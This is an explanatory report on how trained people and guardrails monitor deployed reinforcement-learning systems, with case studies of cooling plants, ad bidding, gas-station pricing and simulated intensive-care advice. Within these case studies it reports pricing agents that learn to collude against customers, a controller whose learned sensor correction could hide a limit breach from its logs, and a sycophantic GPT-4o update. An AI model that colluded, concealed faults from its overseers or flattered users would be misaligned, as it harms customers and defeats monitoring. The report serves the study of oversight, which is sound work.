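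Cursor has far more data than 2,000 trials, so it could detect small changes in common behavior within one cycle. Rare failures remain hard to detect, as do delayed harms, since a two-hour check can't measure whether an edit will cause trouble next month.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers keep a running record called a Reward Report. It describes what a system is built to increase, why its designers chose that goal and what effects they expect. The developers then add what they observe once the system is in use and any changes they make in response.

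The usual alternative, a model card, describes a model at one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card for each version would not be enough, because the cards would not record why the designers chose a learning method or what evidence would show that they were mistaken. A system can also change while the interface outsiders use stays the same.

A hypothetical Reward Report for Cursor Tab might state that the designers aim for suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance because unwanted ones distract programmers. It might add that they would reconsider this aim if people often accepted suggestions and then deleted them. A monitor who read the report would know to track deletions, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

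Nobody could write a thoughtful entry for each of 84 versions a week. But designers probably change the reward much less often than training changes the parameters, so people could document changes to the reward by hand while software logged the versions.

Gilbert and colleagues published example Reward Reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, the MovieLens film recommender and a traffic-control project. They also set up a public repository where others could contribute. There is no public sign that any company keeps a Reward Report for its own live system, or that anyone has tested whether the reports help people find problems sooner.

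### Several learners in one market

A company can track its own updates, but its competitors may have learning systems too. Each system then adapts to others that are also changing. Economists have studied this mostly in pricing, where the main concern is what Rawat calls algorithmic collusion, in which independent pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) reports the best-known simulations. Two firms sold competing products, and each set its price by Q-learning, an RL method that stores an estimated return for every action in every state. In each period, each firm chose one of 15 prices after seeing both firms' prices from the previous period. The firms could not communicate, and each firm's reward was its own profit, with no bonus for cooperating.

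The researchers measured the result as a profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms price like a single monopolist. It was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. For example, if each firm's profit were 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, a gain in that range would mean a profit between 135 and 145.

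The firms had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one firm to lower its price, the other lowered its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. An invented example shows why this keeps prices up. Each firm earns 10 per period when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge a low one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 13 in that period. With a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the high price forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. If the rival responds with two periods of low prices, undercutting is worth

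13 + 0.95 × 6 + 0.95² × 6 + 0.95³ × 200 ≈ 195.6

If the rival did not respond, undercutting once would be worth 13 + 0.95 × 200 = 203. The threat of retaliation makes the high price the better choice.

Later work questioned how far this result applies to real markets. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. One practical difficulty is that the simulated firms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices were high when each firm learned only from the price it had charged, and much lower when it also worked out what other prices would have earned. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, attributed high prices in their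 own simulations to insufficient exploration rather than sophisticated cooperation. Customers pay too much under either explanation, but a firm could fix poor exploration by changing its training.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, studies a real market, German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

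Adopting the software raised average margins by about 9% at stations with local competitors. In areas with just two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it but rose by 28% when both did. Stations without a nearby competitor had no such rise. Better forecasting or lower costs alone can't easily explain this pattern, because they should also have helped a station that adopted by itself or had no rival.

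The study's evidence that stations adopted pricing software is indirect, and it does not establish that the software used RL. The increase appeared about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with slow learning. But a fixed rule that quickly matches every price cut could also discourage rivals from undercutting.

A monitor inside one of these firms might see nothing wrong. The system's reward is profit, which is also the owners' goal, and profit is rising. The logs would contain no messages to a competitor. If the monitor tested a lower price, the rival's response would make the cut unprofitable, so the original price would look right. Price limits would help only if someone had set them using an estimate of the competitive price.

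The harm falls on customers, and detecting it requires data from several firms. Assad and colleagues could look for it because German petrol stations must report their price changes to a public authority.

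## What trained monitors do and the tools they need

Setting operating limits, such as a cap on prices, is one of a trained monitor's jobs. The others are to approve each release, watch the system in use, step in when it goes wrong, and work out afterward what happened. One person rarely does all of this, and each job calls for different knowledge and authority:

| Job | Knowledge of the field | Knowledge of this system | Authority |
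|---|---|---|---|
| Set operating limits | Which conditions cause harm, and at what level | Which of those conditions it measures and can affect | To impose a limit that lowers the reward |
| Approve a release | What a sensible policy would do in familiar cases | What has changed, and what the tests leave out | To refuse or delay the launch |
| Watch live signals | How much variation is normal | What each signal measures and how late it arrives | To get data from other teams and raise an alarm |
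| Intervene | Whether stopping is itself dangerous | How the fallback controller takes over | To stop the system without asking first |
| Review incidents | What should have happened | Which version, inputs and limits applied at the time | To see every log and keep the system off until someone finds the cause |

### Why people can't approve every decision

DiDi's dispatcher matches drivers and passengers every two seconds, or 43,200 rounds a day. A person who checked one round a minute for eight hours would see 480 rounds, or 1.1% of the day's total. Checking every round would take 90 such people, and the checks would still be too slow, because in the minute each one takes, 30 rounds should have run and the drivers in the proposed match would have moved on.

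Reviewing only selected cases can make the work manageable. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 language-model agents that audited patient records, for example to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gives a verdict and a confidence level, and a rule either accepts the verdict or sends it to a clinician. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify them at a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. A person who could do 480 reviews a day could therefore support about 1,220 cases from the first agent or 1,620 from the second. The saving depends on how well the rule picks out the cases an agent gets wrong, and the rule may still accept a wrong verdict if the agent is confident in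 it.

A company can also have people approve policies instead of individual actions. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the researchers' employer, Liveline Technologies, has run in car-part factories since 2023. It manages more than 200 pairs of models, each pairing a simulator of one product's manufacturing process with an RL policy trained in it. The researchers consider this too many for people to manage, so the system retrains, tests and releases new versions without human intervention.

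But each product averages only 3.2 retraining cycles a quarter. At that rate, 200 pairs would go through about 640 cycles a quarter, or ten per working day. Since 78% of retrained models pass the automatic tests, one person reviewing only those that pass would have about an hour for each new policy. So even if people can't do the retraining by hand, they could approve the releases.

### Setting operating limits

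Google, its AI lab DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane built BCOOLER, an RL system for controlling the machinery that chills water for air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its trials at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It was rewarded only for reducing the plant's energy use, so operating limits had to keep it from providing too little cooling. Of these limits, 59 applied to its settings, which software can always enforce, and 24 applied to measurements such as water temperature, which also depend on the weather and on how people use the building.

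The facility managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of their limits conflicted, so no setting satisfied all of them. Others were so tight that even the old controller broke them. The engineers found several of these by comparing the two controllers, because the old one sometimes took sensible actions that BCOOLER's limits ruled out. They then worked with Trane to relax the limits. Someone who knew only the software could have found the conflicts but couldn't have judged which limits were safe to relax.

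Limits are harder to set in medicine, where experts may disagree about what is safe. Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards for the AI Clinician's sepsis treatment, two involving too little treatment and two involving too much. The pressures are in millimeters of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough sign of whether a patient needs more fluid.

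| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 54% of 29,089 cases |
| Blood pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
| Blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 liters of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure of 15 or more | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37% of 9,409 |

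Across 984,269 recorded decision points, doctors made one of these hazardous decisions 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times. It did significantly better than the doctors on three of the hazards, but the difference on the hazard listed third in the table could have been due to chance. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the total to 18,929, or 12% below the doctors' total.

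The retrained system still recommended hazardous treatment almost 19,000 times because a penalty only makes the system less likely to choose an action. A guardrail that blocked these four decisions outright would reduce the count to zero, but it would also block some treatments that doctors give for good reason. For example, patients with one kind of bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure.

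The totals also make the comparison with doctors look clearer than it is. Doctors made the first hazardous decision in more than half of the cases where it could arise, and it accounts for 73% of their total. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate low blood pressure. Some may also have been dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. The researchers counted decisions and did not measure whether avoiding them would have helped anyone.

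### How the BCOOLER guardrail works

Software can check a limit on a setting directly, but a limit on a future temperature requires a prediction. At each step, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the first kind of limit. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use and the 24 limited measurements for each combination over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit, a combination passes if

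average prediction + α × spread ≤ limit

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions, which shows how much the networks disagree, and α sets how cautious the guardrail is. Luo and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F, and BCOOLER considers two actions. The predictions are invented:

| Action | Average prediction | Spread | Sum | Result |
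|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the water temperature setting slightly | 43.8°F | 0.7°F | 44.5°F | Allowed |
| Turn off a pump | 44.4°F | 0.9°F | 45.3°F | Blocked |

The average prediction for the second action is within the limit, but the action fails because the networks' predictions differ too much. If α were 2, the first action would fail too, at 45.2°F.

BCOOLER usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use from those that pass, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. About 5% of the time, it tries a promising but uncertain action to learn from the result. One blocked action doesn't stop the system, but the old controller takes over if no combination passes, if a measurement goes too far beyond its limit, or if a person switches BCOOLER off.

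*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a 2026 study of robot software, describes a more general version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a trusted one and switches between them when a monitored condition changes.

To measure the savings, the BCOOLER team alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old controller for three months at each site. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. In the trial for which Luo and colleagues report compliance in detail, BCOOLER met the comfort and equipment limits about as often as the old controller, though both sometimes broke them. BCOOLER's guardrail is limited by the accuracy of its predictions, and engineers watched closely and fixed problems throughout, so the trials don't show how BCOOLER would have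 performed unattended.

### Bounded exploration at Meta

Exploration needs its own limits. Meta's automatic bidder spends advertisers' money in thousands of auctions a second. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn that at some companies' scale, even a slightly worse policy can lose millions of dollars within hours.

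The researchers needed varied bids to learn from, so they added a small random change to the existing bidder's choices on a small share of traffic:

new bid = normal bid × (1 + random change)

The random change had a standard deviation of 5%, with a cutoff at 50% in either direction. If the normal bid was $2, about two-thirds of the new bids would fall between $1.90 and $2.10, and none could fall outside $1 to $3. In practice, the small standard deviation was what limited the changes, because the cutoff is ten standard deviations away and would almost certainly never apply, even in the 1.2 billion decisions Meta recorded.

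This exploration reduced performance by about 0.5%, close to the most that Meta would accept for two weeks. Training then used only the recorded data. Afterward, Meta discarded the neural networks and deployed only new values for the bidding rule's couple of dozen settings. In two tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad impressions, performance rose by 0.17% and 0.16%. The loss during exploration was about three times the later gain, but it was temporary and affected little of the traffic.

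### Approving a release in stages

Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends releasing a policy in stages. Engineers start with offline tests, which include simulations of extreme conditions and replays of past data. They then run the policy in shadow mode before giving it control of a small part of the real system. They release it fully only after they have tested a rollback to the previous version.

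Knowledge of the field matters even in the offline tests. BCOOLER's networks at first predicted energy use well without using the settings they were supposed to evaluate. The old controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so the networks could predict energy use from the weather and cooling demand alone, and an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

Luo and colleagues worked with cooling experts to write tests of cause and effect, which required knowledge of chillers. For instance, if demand is low enough for one chiller, the model should predict that running two would use more energy. A combined score from a few dozen such relationships became the main basis for deciding whether to release a new model.

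Shadow mode can expose faults that occur only under live conditions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested simulated upgrades to robot software. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults, and shadow mode found the other 40%, including every case of unstable retrying, which depended on live timing. The percentages leave out any faults that both methods missed, and the "live" conditions were simulated.

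Shadow mode can't show how the world responds to the new policy. If DiDi ran a new dispatcher in shadow mode, drivers would still go wherever the old one sent them, so the new dispatcher would always be working with a distribution of drivers created by the old one.

Limited live use fills this gap, but somebody must decide how long it should last. Rawat describes how Facebook's Horizon platform first screens notification policies on recorded data and then tries the promising ones on a fraction of users. The new policy initially performed about as well as the old one and improved as it learned from its own decisions. A reviewer who ended the trial after the first few days might have rejected a good policy. A trial that short could also miss a delayed harm from a different policy.

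Automatic release tests can reject sound updates and pass faulty ones. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, the automatic check rejected 22.5% of sound robot updates, and a separate detector missed three of the twelve faulty updates that went into use. All three misses came from a single simulated run, so the miss rate is very uncertain. A person approving releases needs to be able to investigate rejected updates and refuse ones that passed.

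A rollback test should also cover the version it restores, since the one OpenAI brought back after its GPT-4o update was sycophantic too.

### Watching live signals

The most direct signal is a breached limit. A monitor can also count how often the guardrail blocks an action or the fallback controller takes over, since a rising count may be an early sign of a breach. If these interventions become common, either conditions have changed or the limits need review.

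Unfamiliar inputs are another warning, because the policy may be in conditions it never learned to handle. Liveline's system compares recent sensor data with the training data. One of its measures, the population stability index, divides a sensor's readings into ranges and adds up, over all the ranges,

(current share − training share) × ln(current share / training share)

The index is zero if nothing has changed. If half of the training readings were above some temperature and 80% of the current ones are, the index is 0.3 × ln(1.6) − 0.3 × ln(0.4), or about 0.42. This shows that the temperatures have changed but not whether the policy can handle them. Checking one sensor at a time can also miss an unusual combination of readings that are each normal. In a system like BCOOLER, disagreement among the networks can help, since they should disagree more about situations that were rare in their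 training data.

The override rate, or how often people replace the system's decisions, can reveal problems that no automatic test covers. Liveline normally scores a new policy as 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × process stability − 0.5 × departure from the operators' usual settings. When it removed the last term at one factory for six months, operators overrode 23% of the policies, even though these had passed every accuracy and stability test. The trial covered only 15 policies, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number, so the figure is probably not a simple count.

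Gu and colleagues present the last term as a way to earn operators' trust. It may well do that, but once a company selects policies for resembling what operators already do, fewer overrides no longer show that the policies are better. A low override rate may also result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Monitors therefore need to know why operators overrode a decision, and whether they were still checking the decisions they did not override.

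The fourth signal, which Bista also recommends, is an outcome measured separately from the reward. For BCOOLER, that means tracking comfort as well as energy use. A company can also keep the old policy running for a small group after launch, for comparison. Meta's second bidding test did this, and its 0.16% gain was good evidence that the first result was not a fluke.

Adding more signals doesn't always help, because people can watch only so many. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) considers a person monitoring 32 readings, eight from each of four delivery drones. An alarm for every possible problem could overwhelm the person, and frequent false alarms teach people to ignore alarms. The researchers used RL to train a display that chooses which readings to highlight. In simulations, it often highlighted the important ones but sometimes missed a critical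 situation. The display has not yet been tested with people, and a company that adopted it would have a second learned policy to monitor.

### Intervening

Stopping a system is easiest when something else is ready to take over. In Liveline's factories, a conventional controller runs constantly beside the RL policy, so it can take control without interrupting production. It has taken over while new models were being installed and, in an early deployment, when the policy chose settings outside the range operators were comfortable with. Few medical systems have such a simple fallback. If a doctor ignores the AI Clinician's advice, for example, someone still has to choose a dose.

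BCOOLER's rules made it easier to stop the system than to restart it. Either the engineers or Trane could switch it off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, without first proving that anything was wrong. The old controller then took over, and someone at Trane had to turn BCOOLER back on by hand. This arrangement makes sense where the fallback is safe, because an unnecessary stop loses only some energy savings. Monitors at a company like Meta also can't wait for a meeting before acting, because a bad policy there can lose millions within hours.

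### Reviewing incidents

After a stop, a reviewer has to decide whether the fault lay in the policy, the limits or the data. At the BCOOLER sites, engineers found sensors that got stuck, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. Some measurements used different units from the limits that applied to them. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but engineers found others only by watching BCOOLER's performance closely or investigating why it had lost control. The team's checklist of data problems from the first building saved a lot of time at the second.

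One case shows why a log may not be enough. BCOOLER set a chiller to 47°F, which looked like a violation of the water supply's upper limit of 45°F. It had learned to correct for the chiller's own sensor, which read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so a setting of 47°F produced water that the main sensor measured at 45°F.

That correction is safe only if the main sensor is accurate. If the main sensor were the one reading 2°F low, the water would be at 47°F while every record showed it met the limit. To find out, a reviewer would need the authority to have someone recalibrate the sensors.

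### Whether guardrails can replace monitors

Unlike people, guardrails can check every action immediately and don't get tired. Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents from the learned policies in Liveline's factories since 2023, and the policies scored 10–25% higher on process stability than the conventional controller. If automatic tests and a reliable fallback can achieve this, human monitors may seem like an unnecessary expense. Whittlestone and colleagues expect economic pressure to push companies in that direction as systems become more capable.

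Liveline's figures come from its own internal records. In its factories, product experts still set the penalties for breaking limits, engineers adjust the retraining thresholds for each site, and operators override policies they distrust. The system shows that a company can automate retraining, but it doesn't test whether factories can run without human monitors.

A guardrail covers only hazards that someone has specified and the system can measure. The four hazards specified for the AI Clinician don't include giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure, a danger that Festor and colleagues say a finished system would also have to address. The guardrail in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* covers only one arm of a two-armed robot. OpenAI's launch tests didn't measure sycophancy, so an automatic threshold could not have blocked its April 2025 update for being sycophantic.

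Measuring uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. In the worked BCOOLER example, the allowed action passes at 44.5°F. If the main sensor reads 2°F low, the true temperature is 46.5°F, well above the limit. All ten networks learned from the same sensor, so their predictions may agree closely and still be wrong.

For a known, measurable danger that develops in seconds, a guardrail is still a better first defense than a person watching a screen. It also frees monitors to look for faulty measurements and for harms that nobody thought to limit. Monitors may not find these problems reliably, but a company that removes its monitors has nobody assigned to look for them.

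### Finding people with the right skills

People who understand RL can be hard to hire. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organization RAND for the US Department of Defense, concluded that a lack of specialists would probably limit the department's use of RL. According to the report, the department would also struggle to keep the specialists it had, because other employers compete for them and pay well. The report concerns military command and control, and it doesn't estimate how many monitors any system would need. Private companies can offer higher pay, but hospitals and small manufacturers may face the same difficulty.

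A monitor also needs to know the field, and few people are experts in both RL and, say, intensive care. The BCOOLER project divided the work: RL engineers understood the networks, Trane's staff understood the chillers, and facility managers knew what each building needed. This worked, but it took a lot of time for just two sites. Luo and colleagues write that large-scale use would require less engineering work for each new building. But the team discovered the conflicting limits and faulty sensors while doing that work.

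## How well trained people catch unsafe decisions

In the closest test of whether trained people catch unsafe RL-style advice, doctors in a simulated intensive-care ward in London stopped most of the dangerous recommendations they saw. They might stop a smaller share in a working hospital, where dangerous advice should be much rarer, because people tend to check a machine less carefully when it is nearly always right.

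### The intensive-care simulation

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The team included developers of the AI Clinician, the RL system for sepsis treatment. Each doctor examined six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, paper charts and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and then chose again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

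The researchers, not an AI system, wrote the advice. They made it resemble the output of an RL system and made the unsafe recommendations extreme. One was to dramatically increase vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, so 76 of the 228 trials involved unsafe advice.

| Doctors' response | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
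|---|---|---|
| Stopped it | 83% | 29% |
| Stopped it or asked for a senior opinion | 92% | Not reported |
| Asked for a senior opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The doctors failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The number falls to about six if requests for senior help are counted as stopping the advice, but this assumes the senior colleague would have rejected it, which the experiment did not test. The doctors asked for help in 40% of trials before they had seen any recommendation, so some of these requests were not prompted by the advice. The paper's abstract compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, although only the first figure includes requests for help.

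Doctors with less than five years of intensive-care experience stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and more experienced doctors stopped 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These rates do not quite average to the overall 83%, so one of the figures may be slightly off. The junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the more experienced doctors. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted unsafe advice they had decided to stop.

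Unsafe advice also affected the doses that doctors chose themselves. The researchers measured its influence as

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chose a dose of 0.10, saw a recommendation of 0.50 and settled on 0.14 would score 0.1 for moving a tenth of the way toward the recommendation. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor may therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move their own dose toward it. In at least one of the cases, this shift seemed to come mainly from doctors who had asked for senior help, so a colleague might have corrected it.

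Several features of the test probably made unsafe advice easier to catch. The doctors had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients, and the researchers asked them every time whether they would stop the recommendation. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such extreme doses could inflate the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped. But a mannequin gives a doctor fewer clues than a real patient, and although these doctors had the medical knowledge and authority of a trained monitor, they had never used the system before and lacked a trained monitor's knowledge of it.

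### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe.

The screen also showed four explanations for each recommendation:

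- How much better the system rated its choice than the alternatives.
- How the new doses would change the patient's short-term risk of death.
- Which five inputs had mattered most.
- Which three training examples had been most influential.

Doctors' average number of fixations on these explanations rose from 75 when the advice was safe to 94 when it was unsafe, which was not a statistically significant increase. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. If doctors were using the explanations to work out what was wrong with unsafe advice, we would expect them to look at them more when the advice was unsafe. However, with only 19 doctors, the study was too small to rule out a real increase, and where people look is only a rough guide to what they are thinking about.

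The doctors also did not look back at the chart or the vital-signs monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may have recognized a bad dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but Nagendran and colleagues found no relationship between a doctor's ratings and how much that doctor had looked at the explanations. Like the people who judged the Ms. Pac-Man agents, the doctors could not reliably report which explanations had helped them.

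### When unsafe advice is rare

A third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, and no hospital would use a system that bad. The share of unsafe advice makes a large difference to what a stop means. If u is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, s is the rate at which doctors stop unsafe ones, and f is the rate at which they stop safe ones, then

share of stops that are justified = us / [us + (1 − u)f]

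Suppose that only 1% of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and that doctors stop each kind at the same rate as in the simulation:

| | Simulation | 1,000 recommendations, 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations stopped | 63 of 76 | 8 of 10 |
| Safe recommendations stopped | 44 of 152 | 287 of 990 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 59% | 2.8% |

The doctors tell safe from unsafe recommendations equally well in both columns. When 1% of recommendations are unsafe, they would have to stop no more than about 0.8% of the safe ones for at least half of their stops to be justified.

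Not all of the 287 stops of safe advice are mistakes. Doctors chose widely different doses for the same simulated patient, so a doctor may reasonably prefer another dose to a safe one. An unnecessary stop does little harm unless the system's advice is better than the doctor's. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes research in which having a person double-check an AI system made the results significantly worse when the system alone outperformed people.

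Too many unjustified stops can also make people ignore the justified ones. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley explain that people often stop using alarms that go off falsely, and that designers cause this by setting alarms without considering how rare the danger is. A supervisor who had to investigate 295 stops to find 8 dangerous recommendations might react the same way.

The rates would probably change too. Doctors who had seen hundreds of safe recommendations would have less reason to suspect the next one, so they might stop fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe. If they stopped 60% of unsafe recommendations and 5% of safe ones, they would make about 56 stops per 1,000 recommendations, and 11% of these would be justified. But they would miss four of the ten unsafe recommendations instead of two. These rates are invented, and the simulation gives no way to estimate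 the real ones.

If 1% of a system's advice were unsafe and, like the AI Clinician, it advised on each patient every four hours, it would make an unsafe recommendation about once every 40 hours on a ward with ten patients. Doctors in the simulation saw two in about an hour. Researchers have a practical reason to use a higher rate. At 1%, they would need 7,600 trials to observe 76 unsafe recommendations, which would take nearly 900 hours at the planned seven minutes per trial.

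### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not raise an alarm. The intensive-care simulation tested only the first kind of error.

Other professionals have done much worse than the doctors in that simulation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

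| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. This probably differs from the intensive-care result partly because an extreme drug dose is easier to recognize than a mistaken image rating. The intensive-care doctors had also committed to their own dose before they saw the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that doctors deferred more to a language model when they saw its advice before forming their own judgment.

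Some researchers think experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as people paid to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fit their own work. The few studies that found bias in such experts had much weaker evidence for it.

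The survey is right that people paid to finish quickly have little reason to check. But the mammography result does not fit the survey's pattern, because radiologists read mammograms for a living. The radiologists may have been less careful because they knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, but the intensive-care doctors knew this too.

Experience in the field seems to offer some protection. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback on X-rays reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a much larger difference among 20 radiology residents assessing written breast-imaging cases. Residents at the higher training level had about a tenth the odds of showing the bias, though an estimate based on so few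 people is rough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A company therefore can't assume its monitors will match the detection rate from someone else's experiment.

### Attention and skill

A person may also miss a failure because nothing has happened for hours, or may notice it but no longer know what to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) identified both problems in industrial control rooms. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks they could not automate, including watching for rare faults.

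Bainbridge, a psychologist, cited laboratory studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

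An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. BCOOLER learned to correct for a chiller sensor that read too high, which was harmless, but the same ability could conceal a sensor that was getting steadily worse. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor their own measurements for unusual changes and "fail obviously."

She also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, its operators have no sound basis for judging those decisions and can only ask whether they look acceptable. That was enough in the intensive-care simulation, because the unsafe doses were far outside normal practice. But a system meant to improve on normal practice will sometimes correctly recommend an unusual dose. Festor and colleagues accept that doctors would then have to tell a better treatment from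 a harmful one, possibly without an explanation.

Skill fades when people don't use it. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. An expert who has only watched a screen for years may perform like a beginner. They will also have to take over after something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

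An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a learned policy within seconds has no time to do this, so a fast process needs an automatic fallback.

Bainbridge worried that early automated plants depended on people who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. The same could happen to doctors who use AI advice from the start of their training. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) also raises the possibility that people would not notice their own decline.

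One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impractical, to have them practice on a simulator. A hospital could do something similar by having doctors choose a dose before the system displays its own. This would keep them in practice and might make them less likely to defer to the system, but it would use up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

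### Practice with failures

Simulators can also expose monitors to failures they would rarely see at work. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All of the students first learned to find and repair faults by hand, and the researchers warned them that the aid could fail. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the others.

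In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practiced with missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault soon afterward, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the practiced students overlooked it. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned from practice.

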